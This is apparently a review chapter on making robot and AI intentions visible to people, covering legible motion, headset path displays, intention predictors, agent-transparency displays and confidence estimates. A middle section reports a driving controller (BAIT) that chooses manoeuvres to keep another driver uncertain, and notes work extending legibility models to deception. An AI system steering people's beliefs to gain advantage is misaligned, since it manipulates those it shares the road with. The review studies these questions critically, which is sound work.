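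The model rates the last path highest because it compares only A with B. A real observer might decide that the arm was going somewhere else or had malfunctioned. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limited how surprising a path could be. In tests with novices, exaggeration within the limit made the motion significantly more legible. When the exaggeration went past the limit, people found the motion confusing and were less confident that they knew the robot's intent.

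To compare whole paths, a planner averages the probability of the true goal over time, giving early moments more weight. Suppose this probability is 0.6 early on, 0.8 in the middle and 1 near the end, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. The legibility score is (3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 1) / 6 = 0.73. A path to the same cup with probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 1 scores only 0.62.

These calculations assume that the observer sees the whole movement. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out that a person watches from one position, which biases how she perceives the motion. For example, a curve towards her may be hard to tell from a straight line. The planner in *Legibot* (2024) ignores any part of the path outside the person's field of view and favours routes that keep the robot visible.

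A designer also has to choose which intention the robot's motion should express. Someone meeting a robot in a corridor needs to know on which side it will pass, but may not care which room it is going to. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) compares motion that expresses the robot's goal with motion that expresses the passing side, including versions that adapt to the person's reaction.

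Dragan, Bauman and colleagues found in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* that legible motion led to more fluent collaboration than predictable motion did. Dragan (2015) reports in *Legible Robot Motion Planning* that legibility and predictability also raised ratings of qualities such as trust or comfort. These ratings don't show whether people relied on the robot at the right times.

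*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) measures behaviour more directly. In shared autonomy, a person and a robot control the same movement. The robot infers which object the person wants and helps her reach it. If the robot's movement shows early which object it has inferred, she can stop steering sooner. In a physical experiment, this legible motion reduced users' effort by 27%, compared with 47% in an earlier simulation. The trips took 12% longer (11.13 seconds instead of 9.91) because the robot sometimes left the direct path at first to make its goal clear.

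The researchers attribute the drop in total effort to people recognizing correct inferences and handing over control earlier. Legible motion should also help people notice a wrong inference, but the drop doesn't show whether it does. Testing that would require measuring how often and how quickly people corrected the robot when it was heading for the wrong object.

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) notes that a robot with an obvious goal can still surprise people by replanning abruptly, jittering or recovering from an error in an implausible way. It recommends that the robot move more predictably as uncertainty grows, and that it give way or ask for clarification when movement alone can't resolve an ambiguity.

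*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) describes a way to compare motion with other signals. After each of ten short videos, viewers predict the robot's next action, then rate their confidence in that prediction and how far they would trust the robot to move safely around people. Asking about each separately can reveal a signal that makes viewers more confident or trusting without making their predictions more accurate.

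### Drawing the planned path

A robot arm's movement can show which of two cups it is reaching for, but it rarely shows where the elbow will pass on the way. A designer can show this by drawing the planned path. A motion planner takes the robot's current position, a goal and a map of obstacles, and returns the path as an ordered list of positions. This list exists as soon as the robot has planned its movement, whereas an agent has to build up a belief map while it learns.

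For an arm, each position is a set of joint angles. The display software combines the angles with a 3D model of the arm to work out where every part will be, then converts the result from the robot's coordinates to those of the viewer's headset. Errors in this conversion can make a correct plan appear in the wrong place. Gu, Cosgun and colleagues (2021) drew a mobile robot in a headset. They note in *Seeing Thru Walls* that errors in locating the robot add to errors in locating the headset. Their headset sometimes lost track of its position completely, and the wearer had to walk back to a marker to recalibrate it.

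How far ahead to draw a robot's path depends on how long its plan is likely to last. A longer line gives people more time to react but misleads them more often. Suppose a robot has a 10% chance of changing its plan in any given second. A line covering the next second will be right 90% of the time, but a line covering five seconds will be right only 59% of the time, and one covering ten seconds only 35%.

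In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017) showed a robot arm's whole path as a series of poses, shaded from light to dark blue according to when the arm would reach them. They could show the whole path because the plan was fixed in advance. The shading indicated only time, so a viewer who thought the paler poses were less certain would have misread it.

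Showing alternatives is harder. A planner may find several paths that score almost equally well, but a display of only the chosen path doesn't show that another was nearly chosen. Drawing every candidate as a row of see-through arms would quickly fill the view. In a pilot for *ReachVox* (Hauck, Abdlkarim and colleagues, 2025), six people found that even one path drawn this way cluttered the scene and hid places they needed to see. *ReachVox* also describes an experiment by Gruenefeld and colleagues, in which 18 people judged when an arm would enter a shared workspace. The participants saw the arm's path as lines, see-through poses or a coloured volume marking safe and unsafe regions. They perceived the volume as safest and moved their heads least when using it. A volume can cover several possible paths at once, but it doesn't show which one the robot will take.

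Another option is to let the user choose the path. *EVE* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up to the experiment by Rosen and colleagues. In the follow-up, the robot could replan a movement between the same two points, and the user picked the final path. The user then knows which path the robot will follow, but may have to inspect several proposals first.

ReachVox marks points around an object instead of drawing paths. A point is green if a simulated arm can reach it without a collision, and red if not. Twenty people used it to position a car engine for welding. They took 50.1 seconds per task with the markers and 62.0 without, and needed 1.48 attempts instead of 2.51. The software tested 2.6 million arm positions for each position of the engine, but it moved the joints in steps of 8 to 30 degrees, so a finer search might find a safe arm position for a point marked red.

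A plan may change after its path is displayed, and one solution is to stop it changing. In *Visualizing Robot Intent for Object Handovers with Augmented Reality*, Newbury, Cosgun and colleagues (2021) updated a robot's planned grasp continuously until the user started a handover, then fixed both the plan and the drawing. The drawing then matched the plan, but the robot could no longer adapt if the user moved their hand.

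Gu and colleagues updated their display ten times a second. Their robot could travel at up to one metre per second, so it could move up to 10 centimetres between updates. A separate safety rule made it slow down and reverse when something came too close. The arrow on the display pointed to the robot's goal, so when the robot reversed, it would have moved away from where the arrow pointed. A display needs access to the safety rule as well as the plan to show the next movement correctly.

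### Judging an arm's path

Rosen and colleagues asked 32 people to judge whether a Baxter industrial robot's planned arm movements would hit blocks on a table. Each person judged the same 14 movements in three ways. With a HoloLens headset, they saw the planned poses drawn over the real table. With a monitor, they saw the poses on screen and changed the viewing angle with a mouse and keyboard. With no display, they watched the arm move and pressed a stop button if they expected a collision.

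| | Headset | Monitor | No display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 76% | 66% | 60% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Time per judgement | 11.95 s | 19.39 s | Not comparable |
| Felt able to predict collisions (out of 7) | 5.28 | 3.38 | 4.06 |

Sensitivity, or d′, is a measure from signal detection theory that compares how often people report a collision when there will be one with how often they do so when there won't. Someone who reports a collision for 84% of the colliding paths and 16% of the safe ones has a d′ of about 2. Someone who reports a collision every time catches every collision but has a d′ of zero. The higher d′ with the headset therefore means people could better tell colliding paths from safe ones, and hadn't just become more cautious.

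The abstract reports a 62% reduction in time, and *EVE* repeats that figure. The reduction was actually 38%, because people were 7.44 seconds faster with the headset than with the monitor, which took them 19.39 seconds. The 62% comes from dividing the difference by the headset's time, and is how much longer people took with the monitor. Similarly, the reported 16% gain in accuracy is relative, and equals 10 percentage points.

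The comparison between headset and monitor is fairly strong because the researchers alternated their order. The comparison with no display is weaker because that condition always came first, so people had already practised on the same 14 movements before they put on the headset. The task was also harder without a display, because people had to decide while the arm was moving.

People felt less able to predict collisions with the monitor than with no display, although they were no less accurate with it. The difference in how they felt wasn't statistically significant. The researchers did not measure trust. The experiment shows that people can read a correct drawing, but it didn't test what happens when a drawn path is wrong, because the arm stayed still in both display conditions.

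### Handing a cube to a robot that misjudges its position

Newbury and colleagues tested a display that showed a robot's mistakes. Sixteen people wore a headset while handing an 8-centimetre cube to a robot arm. In half of the trials, the headset showed part of the robot's belief state by drawing a wireframe cube where the robot estimated the real one to be. It also showed the robot's intention by drawing a see-through gripper where the robot planned to grasp the cube.

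Each person completed three handovers with the drawings and three without. The researchers then added an error to the robot's estimate, averaging 10 centimetres in position and 10 degrees around each axis, and each person repeated the six handovers. With this error, the arm moved to the wrong place, and the person had to bring the cube to it.

| Failed handovers | Without drawings | With drawings |
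|---|---|---|
| No added error | 4 | 4 |
| Added error | 10 | 4 |

Each condition also had 48 successful handovers, so with the added error the failure rate was 17% without the drawings and 8% with them. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not test this difference for statistical significance. But it fits the behavior they observed. People who saw the drawings moved the cube to the planned grasp and held still, while people without them kept adjusting their hands as the arm approached.

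The drawings raised average trust from 3.06 to 3.94 out of 5, the rating for understanding the robot's goals from 3.59 to 4.50, and perceived safety from 3.78 to 4.31. Mental load fell slightly. The fluency rating rose from 3.16 to 3.56, but this increase was not statistically significant, although the paper's conclusion lists it among the significant improvements.

In this task, seeing the robot's error allowed people to correct it, so the robot and the person together became more reliable even though the robot's estimate did not improve. The higher trust might look like a bad sign by Chen and colleagues' principle, since the display had revealed errors of 10 centimetres, but people may have been rating how well they could work with the robot. Knowing where the robot is wrong is a good reason to expect the handover to succeed, but not to leave the robot unsupervised.

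Newbury and colleagues also tested whether the drawings helped more when the robot made errors. One analysis found no such effect for any of the five ratings. A second found it for fluency and perceived safety, but the test statistic for safety, 3.77, is just below 3.84, the usual threshold for significance in that test. The trials with added error also always came last, when people had had more practice. The main evidence that drawings matter most when a robot is wrong is therefore the difference between ten failures and four.

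### A mobile robot behind a wall

Unlike legible motion, a drawing can also help when the person can't see the robot. In the experiment by Gu and colleagues, 18 people walked down a corridor to fetch objects from either side of a T-junction while a mobile robot moved around behind the corner. Headphones playing factory sounds kept them from hearing it. They wore the headset throughout. At first it drew nothing, then it drew a 3D model of the robot, visible through the wall, and finally it added an arrow from the robot to its goal.

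| | No drawing | Robot | Robot and arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt risk of collision (out of 7) | 4.1 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Time to fetch an object | 24.6 s | 25.6 s | 25.1 s |
| Time within 1 m of the robot | 4.4 s | 5.0 s | 6.0 s |
| Time within 0.5 m of the robot | 0.6 s | 0.9 s | 1.4 s |

Every participant went through the conditions in this order, which weakens the comparison. By the last trial, they had already fetched ten objects near the robot without being hurt, and that alone could have made them feel safer. Separating the effect of the drawings from that of experience would require varying the order between participants. Gu and colleagues acknowledge the problem but wanted to add one feature at a time.

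People felt that the drawings let them work with less obstruction, but they were no faster. They also spent more time within half a metre of the robot, and the researchers suggest that knowing where it was going made them comfortable near it. The researchers conclude that the display increased physical as well as perceived safety, but they report no count of collisions or near misses. On its own, more time that close to a moving machine would normally count as more exposure to risk. Whether the extra closeness was justified depends on how reliably the robot would have stopped and how accurately the headset placed it.

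Seeing the robot's position may have helped people more than seeing its intention. Twelve of the 18 people named the 3D model as the most helpful feature, and one called the arrow "nice but not super necessary". But another person said that without the arrow they still slowed down to work out the robot's next move. The robot travelled only in straight lines, so an arrow to its goal also showed its path. Gu and colleagues say that how to draw arbitrary paths is an open question.

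### Predictions from an outside model

All three headset systems drew the robot's own plan. An agent trained by reinforcement learning may output one action at a time and have no plan to draw. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a separate neural network to predict the agent's actions, using recordings of the agent playing with copies of itself and with other programs.

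The agents played a version of *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks earn points by serving soup from a shared kitchen, where they often get in each other's way. The predictor received the last ten steps of the game and estimated the agent's next three actions. The screen showed these as arrows and icons of gradually changing size and transparency. The game ran at five steps per second, so the display covered only the next 0.6 seconds.

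The researchers divided 87 people into three groups, which saw trained predictions, random predictions or no predictions. Everyone played with two agents in five kitchens. One agent had trained only with itself, and the other had trained with varied partners and was more cooperative. Teams with the trained predictions scored significantly higher in four of the five kitchens. The fifth had an obvious division of labour that kept the players apart, so there was little for a prediction to improve.

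Including a group with random predictions makes this a better test than only comparing trained predictions with no display. People in this group saw the same kind of arrows but scored no better than people who saw none, so the benefit came from the content of the predictions. They were not told that the predictions were random. They were less satisfied with the predictor than people who saw trained predictions, but still tended to give it 3 or 4 out of 7.

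With human partners, the trained predictor got between 60% and 87% of individual actions right, depending on the agent and the kitchen. If errors were independent, all three arrows would be right in 22% of cases at the lower accuracy and 66% at the higher. In seven of the ten combinations of agent and kitchen, the predictor was less accurate with people than with other programs. People behave in more varied ways than the programs in the training data, and an agent may change course when a person blocks its way, so a person who reacts to an arrow can make it wrong.

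This display can be useful without being faithful, that is, without showing what produced the agent's behaviour. The predictor has no access to the agent's network, so a correct arrow shows only that the agent has tended to act that way in similar situations. An arrow drawn from a plan can be wrong if the plan changes. An arrow from an outside model can also be wrong because the model is inaccurate, and a player can't tell which error she has seen. Wang and colleagues did not report how often people followed wrong predictions. They warn that someone could manipulate a predictor to mislead users, and recommend studying how trust in it changes.

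### Passengers in an automated vehicle

A passenger display in an automated car can show beliefs, predictions and intentions together. When the car approaches a cyclist, for example, the screen can show a box around the cyclist (part of the belief state), a line for her likely path (a prediction) and another line for the car's planned route past her (an intention). Each could reveal a different fault. If the box is missing, the car may not have detected the cyclist. If her predicted path goes straight on while she is signalling a turn, the prediction is probably wrong. If both look right but the planned route passes too close to her, the passenger may want to slow down or take over.

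It is hard to tell from the headset experiments how well this would work. Rosen and colleagues asked people to judge every path, and Newbury and colleagues had them correct errors they knew to expect. A passenger might watch a correct display for hours before a single failure, then have a few seconds to notice it and take control. By then, she may have learned that she doesn't need to look. Participants in the study by Gu and colleagues felt safer and spent more time close to the robot, which gives some reason for caution.

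A test would therefore need some drives in which the car misses an object, wrongly predicts an object's path or plans a poor manoeuvre. Researchers would have to record how often and how quickly passengers took over in those cases, and how often they took over when the car was right.

### Driving that shapes another driver's beliefs

People outside the car have to rely on its movement. If it always gives way, they can learn to take advantage of it. A planner that uses the model behind legible motion to find paths that reveal a goal can also use it to find paths that conceal one. Dragan's thesis extends the model to deception. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) built a controller that chooses a car's movements partly for their effect on what another driver believes.

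The controller estimates φ, the other driver's belief about how the car will behave, from 0 (assertive) to 1 (defensive and will give way). It updates this estimate from the driver's actions and the gap between the vehicles. It also estimates how much weight the driver currently gives to making progress and to avoiding a collision. At each step, it generates 100 possible sequences of its own actions and predicts how the driver would respond to each and how φ would change. A heavy penalty effectively rules out sequences it classifies as unsafe.

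Among the rest, it compares costs that depend on the driver's uncertainty H. This is 1 when φ is 0.5 and 0 when the driver is sure either way. With the researchers' weights, the costs are:

Transparent mode: 0.9 × H² + 0.1 × (1 − φ)²

Unpredictable mode: 0.8 × (1 − H)² + 0.2 × φ²

Suppose one sequence of actions would leave φ at 0.9, where H is about 0.47, and another would leave it at 0.5. In transparent mode, the costs are about 0.20 and 0.93, so the controller favors the first sequence, which leaves the driver expecting the car to give way. In unpredictable mode, the costs are about 0.39 and 0.05, so it favors the second, which leaves the driver unsure whether the car will give way. A third version switches to unpredictable mode when the car's recent merges have succeeded less than 60% of the time or when φ rises above 0.7, and switches back once neither condition holds.

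Thirty people drove in a simple simulator with a steering wheel and pedals while an automated car tried to merge in front of them. Each person encountered each version of the car's controller 20 times in a row, and the researchers varied the order of the versions. The table gives median ratings out of 7.

| | Transparent | Switching | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust that the car would behave safely | 5 | 3 | 2 |
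| Comfort | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Unease | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Drivers trusted the transparent car most, but over repeated encounters they increasingly refused to let it in. They gave way more often to the switching and unpredictable cars, and about equally often to each. Drivers trusted the switching car significantly more than the unpredictable one, but felt about as uneasy with it. They rated its predictability 4, compared with 6 for the transparent car.

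Drivers correctly learned that the car would give way and relied on that to keep their place. Their trust may have been well calibrated, but the outcome was poor for the car and its passengers. The unpredictable version got better results because the other driver couldn't form a reliable mental model of it.

Transparency itself may not have caused either the trust or the exploitation, because the transparent car was also the most courteous one. People may have trusted it because it gave way rather than because it was easy to read. Mun and colleagues also tested a transparent but assertive version on simulated drivers, who took advantage of it as much as they did of the courteous one. They concluded that the car's influence depended on how predictable it was, not on which way the driver expected it to act. But they had programmed the simulated drivers to become cautious when uncertain and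 aggressive when certain, so that result largely follows from the program. They did not test human drivers with a car that clearly showed it was going to merge and then merged.

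## Showing plans, reasons and predicted outcomes to a human supervisor

A drawn path shows where a robot will go, but not the reasons for its route or how likely the plan is to succeed. A supervisor of several vehicles needs both, because a plan can look sensible on a map and still depend on an outdated report. Researchers have therefore tested displays that show an agent's plan and add the reasons for it, the predicted results and how uncertain those predictions are.

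### The SAT model

Many of these displays follow the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. It builds on Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, meaning how well a person understands a changing environment. In Endsley's theory, a fighter pilot first perceives three enemy aircraft, then infers their objectives from their position, and finally projects whether they are likely to attack. The SAT model applies these three levels (perception, comprehension and projection) to the agent. The table applies the model to the air traffic program, using the invented figures from earlier.

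| Level | What the interface shows | Air traffic example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | QF001 should reduce speed and land at 19:00 |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | The landing slot is at 19:00, and the headwind is probably light |
| 3 | The outcomes it projects, with their uncertainty | At its present speed, QF001 would arrive at 18:57 (70%) or 19:02 (30%) |

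In Endsley's theory, each level builds on the one before. A pilot can't predict what other aircraft will do without first noticing them. But an interface can skip a level, because the agent can calculate a projection and display it without its reasons. Chen and colleagues therefore say that not every level is always necessary. When time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. However, an air traffic controller who saw only those two would have no wind estimate to compare with the latest report.

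Lyons had proposed a broader set of models in 2013, which Bhaskara summarizes. Four of them cover what a robot should convey about itself: its purpose, its current task, how it makes decisions and how it senses its surroundings. For example, an operator who knows that a robot combines satellite images with readings from ground sensors can take over when someone has tampered with the sensors. Two further models cover what the robot should convey about the person, including who is responsible for which task and whether the person seems tired or distressed. The original SAT model has no equivalent of these two. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) extends the SAT model to two-way communication, so that a person could, for instance, tell the agent to ignore a constraint that no longer matters.

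### Choosing between two plans

In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues, participants directed unmanned vehicles on missions. An agent recommended Plan A, and participants could accept it or choose Plan B. They also received intelligence messages, so they might know something the agent had not taken into account.

The simplest display showed only the plan. The second added the agent's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage, in a text box and a wheel-shaped chart. The third also showed uncertainty by making parts of the chart and some vehicle icons see-through, and by listing doubts such as how fog would affect speed. The first row below is calculated from the increases Bhaskara reports, treated as percentage points.

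| Display | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 76% | 45% | 31 points |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 33% | 54 points |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 19% | 70 points |

The reasons helped people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Adding uncertainty did not significantly change how often they accepted right advice, but it raised correct rejections from 67% to 81%. This matches display B in the earlier example, where a user becomes more selective without becoming more suspicious of all advice.

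People trusted the way the agent chose its plans more with the fullest display than with the barest. The 2018 paper on the SAT model suggests that an agent that reveals its uncertainty can earn trust in its ability to know its limits, even if it is not very reliable. Chen and colleagues warn that transparency should lower trust in an unreliable agent. Both can be true if people trust the agent's warnings more and its doubtful recommendations less. A single trust rating can't separate these two effects, but the rise in correct rejections suggests that people were not simply deferring to the agent. The supporting information in this experiment was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, so the results don't show how well people would do if the agent's reasons were mistaken.

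Stowers and colleagues used a similar task, but their least detailed display already included reasons. A second display added the predicted success of each plan, and a third also added uncertainty and the assumption the agent had made to deal with it. For example, the length of a search was uncertain, and the agent assumed the missing man would be found quickly. Participants accepted correct advice most often with the third display but rated it the least usable. Bhaskara notes that the researchers did not report full statistics, so both differences may be unreliable.

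### Monitoring a robot in an infantry squad

Two experiments used a simulated robot that carries supplies for soldiers on foot. The earlier one, Boyce, Chen and colleagues' *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (2015), divided 45 students into three groups. The first saw the robot's current status, the second also saw the terrain features that helped or hindered it, and the third saw projections and uncertainty as well. The researchers expected awareness, trust and workload to rise with each addition. Awareness and workload did not differ between the groups, and trust rose over the session only in the second group, which saw the terrain features but no projections.

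Selkowitz and colleagues later tested predicted outcomes and uncertainty separately. Each participant used four displays in varying order while also watching for threats. The first showed the robot's status and surroundings, and the second added the main motive for its current action, such as saving time or resources. The third added predicted outcomes, using one to three red blocks to show the expected loss of resources. The fourth added uncertainty, so that a solid block beside a half-transparent one, for example, meant that the loss would be low but might be moderate.

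The simulation paused when the robot met an obstacle, and participants answered questions about what it was doing, why, and what would happen next. Adding predicted outcomes improved their answers about the robot's reasons and about the future, but not about its current status. The second display had already shown the reasons, but a reason such as "saving time" may be easier to interpret next to the amount of time the robot expects to lose.

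Trust was also significantly higher with predicted outcomes than with either simpler display. Bhaskara's executive summary attributes this increase to the robot's reasoning, but showing reasons without predicted outcomes had not produced it. When the display also included uncertainty, trust no longer differed significantly from its level with the simpler displays. However, according to the 2018 paper, the drop in trust when uncertainty was added was slight and not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that uncertainty reduced trust.

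The robot in both experiments acted on its own, and participants had no recommendation to accept or reject. The experiments measured participants' understanding and attitudes, but not whether they would have stopped the robot at the right moment.

### Rerouting a convoy

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) measured reliance in a more demanding task. Sixty people each guided three vehicles through a simulated city while looking for hostile targets and answering requests for information. During three missions of about half an hour, an agent called RoboLeader recommended 18 route changes, six of them wrong.

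One group of 20 people saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw a reason, such as dense fog in the area. A third group saw the reason and how many hours earlier the agent had received the report. Everyone received messages from a commander about activity along the route, and two messages per mission gave grounds for overriding the agent. The table shows group averages, with wrong rejections calculated from the other two columns.

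| Message | Wrong acceptances, of 6 | Wrong rejections, of 12 | Correct decisions, of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 3.25 | about 0.7 | 14.10 |
| With a reason | 1.14 | about 1.2 | 15.70 |
| With a reason and its age | 2.65 | about 0.7 | 14.70 |

Without a reason, people accepted more than half of the wrong recommendations. People who saw a reason accepted about a fifth, probably because they had something specific to compare with the commander's messages. When people also saw the age of the report, they accepted more wrong recommendations, and their rate did not differ significantly from that of the group without reasons. The effect on total correct decisions was weaker. The group that saw only reasons scored one point higher than the group that also saw the report's age, but this difference was not significant.

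Wright and colleagues say the message's age made it ambiguous. A six-hour-old report of fog might mean the fog had cleared, or only that nobody had sent an update. Participants had no rule for deciding how old was too old, and the researchers suggest that such ambiguity encourages people to go along with the agent.

The group that saw only reasons was the best at rejecting wrong advice but gave the agent the lowest trust ratings, significantly lower than those from the group that also saw the report's age. Lower trust is reasonable when an agent is wrong a third of the time. The reasons-only group also rated the system less usable than either of the other groups did, so a designer who relied on questionnaires would have dropped the most effective display.

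In a second experiment, participants could see potential events on the alternative route as well as the current one. Reasons then had little effect on wrong acceptances, and differences between individuals mattered more. A reason seems to help most when it gives the supervisor information they can't already see.

An earlier study by Wright and colleagues also found that extra detail had mixed results. Participants planned routes for soldiers and, in one experiment, an accompanying robot. The simplest display coloured each stretch of road by the time or energy it required, the next explained why, and the most detailed predicted how each choice would affect the resources left for the mission. Participants used the most fuel with the simplest display and the least with the middle one, but battery use did not differ between displays.

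### The same label for different information

Bhaskara groups these displays as low, medium, high and very high transparency, but displays with the same label contain different things.

| Experiment | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado | Reasons | Uncertainty | None |
| Stowers | Reasons | Predicted success | Uncertainty and assumptions |
| Selkowitz | Main motive | Predicted outcomes | Uncertainty |
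| Wright, soldiers | Reasons | Predicted resource use | None |
| Wright, convoy | Reason | Age of the report | None |

Averaging the results in the "high" column would combine a forecast, a warning and a timestamp. The lower levels vary too. Selkowitz and colleagues' simplest display was meant to cover only level 1, but it also showed the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning, which arguably belongs to level 2.

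These experiments also added each kind of information to the previous ones, so the fullest display always differed from the others in both the kind and the amount of information. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) found this cumulative design in all 17 experiments they reviewed in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. The design can't test Chen and colleagues' suggestion that an action and its projected outcome may be enough when time is short, because that test requires a display with levels 1 and 3 but not 2.

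The theory behind the displays also lacks a direct test. In the model, transparency gives operators a more accurate mental model, which leads to better-calibrated trust and then better decisions. Of the five research projects that Bhaskara reviewed, only Selkowitz and colleagues' measured situation awareness, and none measured mental models. Answering questions about a robot's current plan is easier than predicting what it would do in an unfamiliar situation. Without testing people on such predictions, researchers can't tell whether they understood the agent or only used the extra information to check individual recommendations.

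### Combining the results

Two meta-analyses from 2023 reached different conclusions. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, found that transparency had a large average benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, according to a summary in *Transparent systems, opaque results*. Transparency also raised situation awareness and made people depend more on automation. Greater dependence alone could explain some of the gain in accuracy, as with display A in the earlier example. Sargent and colleagues also counted raw data, stated confidence and instructions about the algorithm as forms of transparency, so their category is even wider than Bhaskara's.

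In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. This does not show that transparency has no effect. Suppose it raised scores by 12 points in five studies and lowered them by 4 in the other five. The average gain would be 4 points, but the results would vary so much that the 95% confidence interval would run from about −2 to 10, so the true average could still be zero. In the abstract of a talk for TorCHI, a Toronto human-computer interaction group, Rajabiyazdi argues that different ways of implementing transparency have produced contradictory results even in similar settings. In her own experiment, 24 people used a machine-learning system to plan maintenance, and she found no evidence that showing a rationale improved reliance or effectiveness.

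Van de Merwe and colleagues' 2022 review found an overall trend towards a benefit, but did not calculate an average effect. The trend was clearest when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised the agent, and less clear when they only monitored it. Two weaknesses in the evidence are that 12 of the 17 experiments used people with no expertise in the task, and that sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. Results also differed between measures. In one experiment, awareness improved when researchers measured it by pausing the task to ask questions, but not when participants rated it themselves. The reviewers suggest that self-ratings may reflect confidence more than awareness.

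Two narrative reviews from 2020 each covered five experiments, two of which appeared in both. Bhaskara and colleagues found emerging evidence that transparency helps people use automation more accurately, but no steady improvement as displays showed more information. Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson judged that tests of transparency models were largely incomplete or inconclusive.

### Whether extra information overwhelms people

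Bhaskara suggests that too much transparency may overwhelm operators. This suggestion draws on Wright and colleagues' results and on Selkowitz and colleagues' finding that awareness did not improve further when they added information about uncertainty. Chen and colleagues had also expected workload to rise with more information. If overload caused these results, people should report more effort or take longer to decide.

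The more detailed displays mostly did not increase workload or slow decisions. Mercado, Selkowitz and Wright, each with colleagues, measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire covering factors such as mental demand, time pressure and effort, and found no overall differences between displays. Average decision times in the convoy experiment were 7.6, 7.5 and 8.1 seconds, which also did not differ significantly. The detail that apparently caused the harm was a single number of hours. Its ambiguity explains the result better than the amount of information does, especially as Mercado and colleagues' fullest display produced the best decisions.

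In van de Merwe and colleagues' review, only two experiments showed a rise in workload, while the other studies that reported workload found no change or a reduction. One of the two recorded longer eye fixations on fuller displays. In the other, the increase came mainly from ratings of physical demand, which the researchers attributed to having more text to read. The 2018 paper on the SAT model cites work outside that sample, by Helldin and colleagues, in which information about a sensor's accuracy and uncertainty improved target classification but slowed decisions and raised workload.

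More recent experiments suggest that transparency lowers workload. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) reports that higher transparency improved accuracy, decision time, workload and trust. Feedback on how well people's trust was calibrated did not make their use of the advice more accurate. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also reports that people decided more accurately, faster and with less effort when advice came with more of its reasoning. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) compared medium and high transparency in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. With high transparency, correct decisions took 13.5 seconds rather than 18.0, and workload ratings were slightly lower (53.0 compared with 57.6). Trust depended on the automation's reliability but was not affected by transparency.

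A display may save effort by doing work that people would otherwise do in their heads, such as comparing the travel times of two vehicles. But workload ratings can't rule out overload, because someone who finds a display too complicated may ignore part of it and feel no busier. To detect this, researchers would have to record which parts people looked at and whether they used that information in their decisions.

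### Experienced operators

The most realistic tests took place in a nuclear power plant simulator. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operating crews. The first two concerned automation of individual components, such as controllers and protection systems that act without an operator's command. The transparent interface showed automatic activity beside the relevant component and gave details on separate displays. In some conditions, it also used spoken messages.

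Van de Merwe and colleagues' review gives the results in more detail. With component-level transparency, operators responded faster to faults, noticed more deviations in the process, completed more of their goals and found the task less complex. Their situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, when they heard spoken feedback on which equipment had failed and why. Hearing only what had failed made no difference, which fits the convoy task, where giving reasons also helped.

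In the third experiment, an agent carried out the procedure for starting the plant from cold, and operators had to intervene when it was interrupted. In the transparency condition, operators had extra screens showing the agent's current step, alerts, and past and planned actions; otherwise they had to infer its progress from the plant's readings. The screens did not improve awareness, workload or goal achievement. Operators who had them noticed fewer process deviations and checked system information less often.

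Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be cautious about assuming that benefits for component automation carry over to agents. The comparison doesn't isolate the reason, because the type of automation and the position of the information both changed. Operators may have watched the agent's screens instead of the plant's, or they may have checked less because the screens reassured them. An experiment that showed the agent's actions beside the equipment they affected could help separate these explanations.

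Another study with professionals had a more encouraging result. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from a system that steers ships to avoid collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected the navigators' awareness and task performance but not their workload. An absorbing display had less to distract them from, because their task was to interpret the system's information, whereas the nuclear crews also had to watch a plant.

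## Stating how sure the system is

In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, supervisors rejected more wrong plans when the display also showed the agent's uncertainty. Many systems express uncertainty more briefly, with a percentage beside an answer or a phrase such as "I'm not sure". This helps only if the system's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right, which depends partly on how designers obtain the confidence estimate.

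### Where the figure comes from

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and designers can use these probabilities as a measure of confidence. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, took the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and scaled them to add up to 1. If the letters had probabilities of 0.6, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, the confidence in A would be 0.6 / 0.9, or 67%. For short-answer questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the confidence.

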